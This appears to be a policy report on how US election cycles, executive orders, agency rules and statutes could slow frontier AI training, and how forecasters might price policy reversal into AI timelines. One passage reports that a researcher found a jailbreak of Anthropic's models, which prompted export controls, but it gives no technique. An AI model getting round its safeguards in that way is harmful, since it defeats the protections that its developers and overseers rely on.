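# US Election Cycles and Policy Reversal Risk in AI Timeline Forecasts

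## Why would a US election change a forecast of AI progress?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability. Some forecasters ask when AI will write software without human engineers, and others ask when it will match the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. One older forecast, based on the computation that produced intelligence in nature, gave probabilities of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to a January 2023 review by the research institute Epoch AI.

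A US election could change a forecast of AI progress because several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American companies subject to federal law. Congress, the president or a federal agency could slow their work, and elections decide who holds those offices and who can later undo their predecessors' policies. A forecaster therefore has to consider both whether strict federal rules will be adopted and whether they will remain after the officials who made them leave office.

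### What goes into a timeline

Most explicit forecasting models start from compute, the amount of calculation developers use for AI. Much of it goes into training runs, the computations that produce AI models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade because of better chips and bigger budgets.

Developers also find better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less calculation. *GATE* (2025), which documents a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, cites an estimate that the compute a language model needs for a given performance halves roughly every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Forecasters multiply this gain by the fourfold annual growth in compute to get the growth of "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. The result is about elevenfold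 a year, but it would be eightfold on the wider evidence in *GATE*, which is nearer to one halving a year. *From AGI to ASI* uses tenfold a year and calls that conservative.

Forecasts also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, since faster research could produce better AI, which could speed up research further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of research could shorten the final stretch before full automation to a few years. According to the review, the model's output depends mostly on Davidson's assumptions about the speed of automation, which are uncertain.

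Policy seldom appears among these inputs. A modeler who extends a trend line assumes, usually without saying so, that the government will keep doing what it did while the trend formed. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explicitly states that its dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government slowdown. This assumption is defensible because it separates a technical question from a political one, but a forecast of when AI will actually reach a milestone has to account for politics too.

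The correction could be large. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 50% reliability. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. In the paper's illustrative scenario, AI that can do month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. This slowdown comes from a forecast of compute rather than a law, but a legal cap on compute would affect the same input. The result depends on the contestable assumption that software alone cannot cause an explosion of progress.

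### Which rules could move a timeline

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Bills usually identify frontier models by training compute and developer revenue. In this report, a *stringent frontier rule* is a federal requirement that can delay, cap or forbid the training or internal use of a frontier model. Disclosure requirements do not qualify.

A policy changes a timeline mainly by affecting training or internal use, because a timeline forecasts when a capability will exist, not when it will be sold. The AI Futures Project's main milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers if it could have only one of them for coding. A company could reach that point with a model it had never released. A ban on public release would therefore barely change the date, though lost revenue might slow the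 next training run.

Several current proposals sound strict but fall short of the definition. A November 2026 analysis in the National Law Review lists mandatory incident reporting and independent audits before release among the ideas of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Reporting is disclosure, and an audit before release comes after the training run has ended. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions a business group's call for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which also concerns release. It also cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This would cover the feedback inside companies that shortens timelines,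 but it would still be a disclosure rule unless a bad audit could stop the work.

A license would be different if companies needed one before starting a training run. Democrats are divided on licensing, according to the same National Law Review analysis, and some prefer a federal charter like a bank's. A charter's strictness would depend on what a company could not do without one.

### Three instruments, and who can undo them

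An executive order is a presidential directive to federal agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a primer from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. It needs no vote, and it stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone revokes it. A successor can revoke it by signing another order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes how George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy, George W. Bush reversed Clinton, and Barack Obama reversed Bush, each within about a month of taking office. Congress can also nullify an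 order that rests on delegated power, or write an order into statute so that a later president cannot revoke it.

When someone challenges a president's order, the court asks whether a statute or the Constitution authorizes it. In 1952, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck down the order in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has guided courts since. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and least when the act runs against Congress's will. A president who ordered a company to stop a training run would therefore want a statute that authorized the order. Courts can defer to the president when the statute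 is broad. In 2018, the Supreme Court upheld Donald Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries under an immigration law that gives presidents wide discretion.

An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency issues under authority granted by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual process. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, responds to them, and publishes a final rule, which normally cannot take effect for another 30 days. For most agencies, a White House office also reviews significant rules before publication, so the president can influence a rule well before it is final. A court may vacate the final rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required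 procedure.

Undoing a rule takes longer than revoking an order. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that the agency must generally repeat the whole rulemaking procedure, and that courts examine a repeal as closely as a new rule. The agency must give good reasons for the change and address the facts that supported the old policy. Unfinished rules don't have this protection, and new administrations routinely tell agencies to stop work on them and withdraw any still awaiting publication.

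Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers of Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majority. The filibuster, which forces most bills to get 60 of 100 Senate votes to reach a final vote, does not apply. The president must still sign, or two thirds of each chamber must override the veto. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) notes that presidents can be expected to veto resolutions against their own administration's rules. The act therefore matters mainly after a new administration takes office, for rules from the last months of the old one. Once a rule is cancelled, the agency may not issue it again in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law that allows it.

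A statute is a law passed by Congress and signed by the president, or passed over a veto. According to *A Political Shakeup* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. No president can repeal a statute alone. Courts can strike one down for breaching the Constitution, as the Supreme Court did in 1998 with a law that had let presidents cancel individual provisions of bills. Otherwise, repealing a statute takes a new one, which must clear the same hurdles. The obstacles that block strict laws in most years therefore also make them hard to repeal once passed.

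### The political calendar

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which meets in January 2027. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that Trump, a Republican, keeps his veto over whatever Congress passes. The United States will then have divided government, meaning that different parties hold the presidency and at least one chamber. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a stringent executive order would need his signature, a stringent agency rule would have to come from his own administration, and a stringent statute would need his consent or two thirds of both chambers.

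Voters will choose a president, the whole House and about a third of the Senate in November 2028. The new Congress takes office in early January 2029, and the new president on January 20. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so a different president will have the power to revoke his orders even if his party keeps the White House.

If one party wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress, its unified government may last only two years. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, which follow in November 2030, and the next Congress meets in January 2031. Even during those two years, most legislation would still face the 60-vote threshold in the Senate.

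### Four questions for the forecaster

The effect of an election on a timeline depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Will the government adopt a stringent frontier rule, and by which instrument?
2. When would the rule bind? A signature is not a compliance date. Agencies may have to write further rules first, and a court may suspend them.
3. Would it slow training? A cap above what developers plan to use changes nothing. Foreign competition matters as well, if the timeline is for the world and not for American companies. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites a measure that puts Chinese developers about four months behind, although its authors suspect that the true gap is wider. If only US developers had to stop, the worldwide delay might not much exceed that gap.
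4. How long would it last?

The rule must clear each of the first three in turn to cause any delay. If the odds are even at each, given that it cleared the one before, the chance of any delay is one in eight. The fourth determines how much delay there is.

The timing of regulation deserves the most care, because people arguing over whether strict rules are coming easily forget it. The AI Futures Project's simplest model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. One of the group's forecasters puts uplift at 2 today, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that is the spring of 2028. If a new president took office in January 2029 and signed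 a strict statute that took effect in January 2030, it would not delay this system, however severe, well drafted or permanent it was, because on this forecast the system would already exist.

If the excess instead doubles every 15 months and nothing else changes, the Automated Coder would arrive around the end of 2031 without the rule. The rule would take effect 23 months before that date. If it halves the speed of progress, those 23 months become 46 and the date slips to late 2033. If a court vacates the rule after one year, the delay is only about six months, and less if developers have kept buying chips in the meantime and can catch up.

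Forecasters assign probabilities to a range of dates rather than picking one, so a rule can change only the probabilities for dates after it takes effect. If a forecaster puts 60% of the probability before 2030, a rule that takes effect in 2030 can affect only the remaining 40%, however strict it is.

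## Has any federal action so far constrained a frontier training run?

As far as the public record shows, no federal action up to early December 2026 required an American laboratory to delay, shrink or stop a training run. The Commerce Department came close for 18 days in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals, including the developer's own employees, from using two finished models without a license. That directive restricted internal use, which the definition of a stringent frontier rule covers. All other federal actions asked laboratories for reports or voluntary cooperation, or gave instructions to somebody else.

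### Reports without permits, 2023 to January 2025

In July and September 2023, the Biden administration brokered voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites these commitments as a precedent. The companies agreed to test models before release, but the commitments did not limit what they could train.

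Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, imposed legally binding reporting requirements on developers. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense and demand information from it. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 total arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the run, the security around it, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and how the model did in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

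A laboratory therefore had to report to the government before and during training, and submit test results afterward. The order gave Commerce no power to refuse a run, so a company could file its report and start training the same day. The threshold was also above the compute used to train models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists government as the main target in its entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

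In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to compel these reports. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly and extended them to runs planned for the next six months, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, hours after he took office and about a year after the reporting began.

A week earlier, Biden's Commerce Department had issued the AI diffusion rule, which set worldwide terms for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost nothing, and most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The rule also required a license to send abroad the weights of the most capable closed models, defined by the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

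American laboratories did not need a license under this rule to train in American data centers. The rule did affect where the big American cloud companies could build. To get a general authorization, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. That might have moved some future training runs back to the United States, but it would not have stopped them.

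Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. The rule's license requirement for model weights may still be on the books. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes it as a requirement that Commerce does not currently enforce. If it does remain, a later administration could start enforcing it.

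### Clearing away obligations, 2025 to March 2026

Three days after revoking Order 14110, Trump signed Order 14179. In it, he directed three White House advisers to immediately review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the old order, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces parts of the US Code. Agencies then had to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new aim of American dominance in AI. The order also called for an action plan.

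The plan, released in July 2025, made more than 90 recommendations to agencies, including speeding up data center permits and removing regulations that slow AI development. It assigned some work on frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests models for national security risks. Laboratories work with CAISI by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had done the same by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

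Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulatory body. Congress had not enacted it by July.

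### Claude Mythos and the June order

The administration changed course in the spring of 2026 without an intervening election. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations, to strengthen their defenses. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, a newsletter article citing the Wall Street Journal, the White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access. Officials feared that the model's capabilities would reach the wrong hands, and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve both more customers and the government.

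The White House had no specific legal authority to block the model, and in theory Anthropic could have ignored the request. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." But the government had leverage. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology. It was reportedly the first time the government had publicly applied the label to an American company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic brought two legal challenges. A federal judge paused the label in one, and an appeals court refused to in the other.

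The request held Mythos back only briefly, if at all. On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access from roughly 50 organizations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order, sets up a voluntary review for companies. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using classified tests of their cyberattack capabilities. A developer may ask for that decision while a model is still under development. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a mandatory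 license, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, so the order offers no basis for requiring a permit to train.

Earlier drafts of the executive order were stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a review that an early draft would have made mandatory. A later draft gave the government 90 days of access, which the White House cut to 30 after Trump put off signing in May. He told reporters that the draft would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but companies had not seen its details when the White House called them in for a briefing, according to Semafor's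 *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

On June 5, Trump also signed a national security memorandum telling agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It replaced a Biden memorandum that had prioritized cautious governance, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The new memorandum's directives with deadlines were addressed to government departments.

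### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licenses, his Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The order did not prevent this, because Section 3(c) limits only the powers in its own section and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

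The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. It required a license for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, to use either one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the ban extended to its own foreign employees and that, to be sure of complying, it had to switch off both models for every customer. Reddie allows that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company.

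The two sides disagreed about the cause. A researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had passed the finding to the administration. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that the letter had not received interagency review and had not needed it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

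Commerce lifted the controls in stages. By June 26 it had allowed listed companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted American organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in the same weeks, after a similar government request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

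Both Anthropic models had already finished training, so the directive could slow the next run only by taking tools away from the people building it. If the models had doubled every engineer's speed and every engineer had worked without them for all 18 days, the company would have lost nine days of work at its usual pace. The real loss must have been smaller, because the directive did not cover American staff or any of Anthropic's other models.

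### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's new name for AI). The one-page accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring lists four commitments: internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, a company team to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them. The controls are meant to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to keep models from hacking other systems.

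The Accord therefore does apply during a training run. A company that honored its commitments might discover something halfway through a run and decide to stop, but the decision would be its own, and no agency could punish a company that continued. According to Crowell & Moring, the text suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Vice President JD Vance said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In early December the companies committed to forming the teams and hiring auditors by the end of the year, and to having the oversight committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

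Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do. At its first meeting it commissioned a study by the president's science advisers whose topics include "model control and accountability," according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in the conservative outlet RedState. That topic could lead to proposals about training. In public, Clayton has discussed a milder disclosure rule, saying the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task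 Force* (2026) describes a separate Justice Department task force meant to pursue foreign agents, criminal organizations and fraud.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls on China | October 2022, extended October 2023 | Binding agency rules | Limit the chips available for runs in China |
| Voluntary commitments | July and September 2023 | None | None |
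| Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Binding duty to report | Reports on runs above 10^26 operations; no approval needed |
| Commerce reporting rule | Proposal of September 2024 | None; Commerce never finished it | None |
| AI diffusion rule | January to May 2025 | Binding on paper; Commerce dropped it two days before the compliance date | None on runs in the US; might have moved some runs home |
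| Order 14179 | January 2025 | Binds agencies | None; ordered a review of earlier duties |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | None | None |
| Order 14365 | December 2025 | Binds agencies | None; targets state laws |
| Legislative framework | March 2026 | None; a proposal to Congress | None |
| Request to limit Claude Mythos | Spring 2026 | None | None |
| Order 14409 | June 2026 | Binds agencies; voluntary for companies | None; developers may consult the government about unfinished models |
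| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 to 30, 2026 | Binding license requirement | Stopped no run; barred foreign staff from using two finished models |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | None | Promise to monitor models during training |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Advisory | None so far |

### Do policy swings matter if so little has been binding?

In January 2025 the presidency passed from a party that wanted federal oversight of AI to one that wanted very little. The new administration revoked the reporting order on its first day and dropped the diffusion rule in May. No laboratory had been waiting for permission to train, so none could start sooner because of the change. One could argue that if the largest reversal in federal AI policy so far did not affect training, forecasters can ignore elections and extend the trend.

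This account holds for 2025, but using it as a forecast also requires assuming that future rules will be as weak as the old ones. The repeal of a weak rule doesn't show what adopting or repealing a strong one would do. The record is also short. If the chance of a stringent rule on training were 20% a year, three years without one would still happen about half the time. At 50% a year, it would happen one time in eight. Three such years are good evidence against a very high annual probability, but they are too few to distinguish 5% from 20%.

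The argument also leaves out chips, because it covers only American laboratories. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) explains that the October 2022 controls aimed to keep Chinese firms from getting the chips needed to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the notice that extended the controls, states that the government had tried not to undercut American leadership in technology. Washington has therefore acted on the main input to training runs, but in another country. The controls may even leave more chips for American buyers.

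These rules also get reversed, sometimes within a single presidency. Trump's administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, agreed to allow them in July, and in December announced that it would allow sales of the stronger H200. These reversals barely affect a forecast for the leading American company. They matter more for a worldwide timeline in which an American rule stops American companies, because chip supply would then help determine how soon Chinese developers reached the same point.

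Another objection is that the 2023 rules were written when models were weaker. Executive Order 14110 regulated systems that did not yet exist, so officials could repeal it without any visible loss. Mythos changed that, and by spring 2026 the administration that had revoked the order was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Stronger models had shifted federal policy under the same president, so a forecaster who ties the chance of regulation only to election dates will miss some of it.

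But the outcome of that episode also favors the skeptics. Even after a model alarmed national security officials, Trump cut the review from 90 days to 30, kept it voluntary and signed a text that disclaims any permit requirement for development. The tests measure hacking ability, and the review window opens after the model exists but before its release. More capable models have clearly made federal action more likely, but there is much less evidence that they have made federal limits on training more likely.

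The last objection is that control of release can turn into control of development, and the June directive is the best evidence for it. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export." Reddie points out that it is open to dispute whether this clearly covers access to an AI model, but Commerce acted as though it did. On that reading, the rule treats a French engineer in Anthropic's own office the same way as a customer in Paris. A similar letter about a model still in training would keep a laboratory's foreign engineers away from their own run, which would make it a stringent frontier rule in practice even if nobody had meant to regulate training. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes broad implications for development as well as deployment.

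A ban on release could slow the next training run by reducing revenue, but in the short term it may speed that run up. A company that cannot sell its best model can use the chips that would have served customers for research instead. The White House worried that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more Mythos customers, which suggests that serving customers and research compete for chips.

The June case offers only partial support for the idea that such controls would last. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 ban after two weeks, in the first round of easing, so it apparently did not much want to interfere with the company's internal work. A government that did could have withheld the exemption. The directive also took effect the evening it arrived, with no vote, public comment or further rulemaking. A similar letter could therefore take effect quickly enough to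 affect even a milestone forecast for 2028.

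## How often do presidents revoke their predecessors' executive orders?

Presidents have left in place about three quarters of the executive orders signed since 1937. On average, they revoke only about 11% of the orders from one presidential term during the next. These averages are a poor guide to AI orders. Trump revoked at least 44% of Biden's orders within eight weeks of returning to office in January 2025. He revoked Order 14110, which required AI developers to report their largest training runs, on his first day back.

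### The record since 1937

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, examined all orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. Here, it measures the time from an order's signing to its revocation. Orders still in force at the end of the period count as having lasted at least until then. Thrower used a version called the Cox model, which estimates how much each feature of an order, or of the politics around it, raises or lowers the hazard rate, the probability per year that an order still in force is revoked. The model does not require an assumption about how the hazard rate changes as an order ages.

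Thrower found that presidents were more likely to revoke orders signed by ideologically distant predecessors. Orders signed under divided government lasted longer. She attributes this to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress, which gives their successors less reason to revoke them. Foreign policy orders and orders based on a recent statute also lasted longer. Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of study notes, lists reductions in the hazard of revocation of 20% for divided government, 24% for foreign policy and 30% for a recent statute. These figures are rough at best because the notes are unsigned.

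The finding about statutes is narrower than it sounds. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript that uses the same kind of data, counts an order as having recent statutory authority only if it cites a law passed within the preceding year. The duties that Order 14110 placed on AI developers rested on a law from 1950, which would not count as recent.

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected Thrower's data and extended it to January 2021. Thrower had assigned revocations by calendar year, which credited 65 of them to the wrong president because presidents change partway through January. The corrections left the main results similar, but the estimated effect of each main political variable could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which control variables were included. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the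 most robust, so it deserves the most weight in a forecast.

The corrected data contain roughly 1,600 revocations among about 6,500 orders, or 25%. In 1986, Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single order, and his White House called them "obsolete or inactive." Without those revocations, the share falls to 19%.

To avoid counting such housekeeping, Lowande and Poznansky checked whether a president revoked each order during the next full presidential term. Presidents revoked 11% of orders in that period. The probability was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued under unified government.

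They also found that presidents eventually revoked 30% of the orders with reversible effects, and 21% of those that did something hard to reverse, such as selling land or moving property. In 2015, for example, Barack Obama recalled grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the military had scrapped much of the equipment, and the revocation had no practical effect on what the police received. A limit on training runs would be reversible because it works only while somebody enforces it, though revoking it would not restore the time a laboratory had already lost.

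*Between Two Fires* estimates that the odds of revocation in a given year are 86% lower when the current president faces an opposing Congress, which can retaliate by holding hearings or blocking nominees. If that is right, a president who takes office in January 2029 with an opposing Congress might revoke fewer orders than recent presidents have. But the estimate depends on the same kind of modeling that Lowande and Poznansky found fragile, and no recent handover tests it, because the last five presidents to take over from the other party all started with unified government.

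### What happened at the last five handovers

The Federal Register, the government's official journal, keeps disposition tables that list what happened to each executive order. They show a steep rise in early revocations over the past quarter century.

*Between Two Fires* counts 25 Clinton orders that George W. Bush revoked in his first year, nine Bush orders that Obama revoked in his, and 11 Obama orders that Trump revoked in 2017. The Federal Register lists 291 orders by Bush and 276 by Obama, so Obama revoked about 3% of Bush's orders in his first year, and Trump revoked about 4% of Obama's.

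Biden went much further, revoking 42 (31%) of the 137 orders Trump signed from 2017 through 2019. He revoked 33 of those in his first 100 days and nine in the rest of his term. According to Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024), half of the 42 orders Biden signed in his first 100 days were directly aimed at revoking Trump administration actions.

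Trump revoked 67 of Biden's 162 orders on his first day back, using the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The employment law firm Littler's *Rescinded Order Tracker* lists two more, on reproductive health care, that he revoked four days later. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), signed on March 14, revoked at least three others. In total, he revoked at least 72 of Biden's orders, or 44%, well within the first 100 days of his second term.

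| Handover | Orders by the outgoing president | Revoked early by the successor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton to Bush, 2001 | Not compared | 25 in the first year | Not computed |
| Bush to Obama, 2009 | 291 | 9 in the first year | 3% |
| Obama to Trump, 2017 | 276 | 11 in the first year | 4% |
| Trump to Biden, 2021 | 137 (those from 2017 to 2019) | 33 in the first 100 days | 24% |
| Biden to Trump, 2025 | 162 | At least 72 in the first 100 days | At least 44% |

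Two handovers are weak evidence of a trend, and both were unusual. Each followed a single term, so the orders were recent and the outgoing president's opponents still remembered them. In 2025 Trump was also restoring his own policies. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, lists three Biden orders that had revoked Trump's first-term orders on regulation and that Trump then revoked. A president who takes office in 2029 will not have a first term to restore. Still, presidents of both parties have now revoked a larger share of their predecessors' orders, so a forecast for 2029 should not assume a return to the 3% and 4% of the earlier handovers.

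### Choosing the comparison

The usefulness of a base rate depends on its reference class, the set of past cases it comes from. The class of all executive orders includes annual pay adjustments, revisions to the military's court-martial manual and sanctions on foreign governments. Few successors have any reason to cancel these, so including them lowers the rate, although they have little in common with an order that restrains a rich and politically active industry.

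No official list of contested orders exists, but the date of signing is a usable substitute, because new presidents spend their first 100 days on the promises that most divide them from their predecessors. By March 14, 2025, Trump had revoked at least 33 of the 42 orders Biden signed in his first 100 days, or 79%. The nine that remained include sanctions over Burma and Russia. On his first day, Trump revoked 36 of the 120 orders Biden signed later, or 30%.

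The early orders probably overstate the risk for an AI order signed in the middle of a term, since many existed only to cancel something Trump had done, while the later orders probably understate it because more of them are routine business. For a strict order on frontier AI that passes to a president of the other party, a revocation probability between 44% and 79% is easier to defend than 11%. The best estimate within that range depends on what the incoming president has promised. Trump's 2024 campaign, for instance, announced he would reissue a 2020 order on dismissing federal employees that Biden had revoked.

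The number could also be below that range. Trump's White House considered a mandatory review of frontier models in spring 2026, so opposition to AI rules no longer follows party lines as closely as it did in 2024. If both parties came to want some control over training, a strict order could become as ordinary as a sanctions order, and successors might leave it in place.

### From a four-year share to an annual hazard

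Timeline models usually move forward year by year, so they need an annual hazard and not a share for a whole term. With the 11% figure, the conversion goes like this:

1. If presidents revoke 11% of orders over four years, 89% survive.
2. Suppose that the hazard, *h*, is the same every year. An order survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, and four years with probability (1 − *h*)^4.
3. Set (1 − *h*)^4 = 0.89 and take the fourth root, which gives 1 − *h* = 0.971.
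4. The annual hazard is therefore 0.029, or 2.9%.

Dividing 11% by four gives nearly the same answer, 2.75%, but that shortcut fails when the share is large because it doesn't account for fewer orders remaining to revoke each year. For Biden's early orders, 79% divided by four is about 20%, whereas the correct annual hazard is 32%.

| Reference class | Share revoked over the next term | Annual hazard |
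|---|---|---|
| All non-ceremonial orders, 1937 to 2020 | 11% | 2.9% |
| Trump's orders of 2017 to 2019, under Biden | 31% | 8.7% |
| All of Biden's orders, under Trump | At least 44% | At least 13.7% |
| Biden's first 100 days of orders, under Trump | At least 79% | At least 32% |

The last two rows are minimums because they count revocations only up to March 2025. *Between Two Fires* gives a much lower annual rate than any row, 1.1% for orders from 1955 to 2013, which would mean about 4% of orders revoked over four years. The rate is lower largely because it averages over every year of an order's life, including decades when the White House pays the order no attention.

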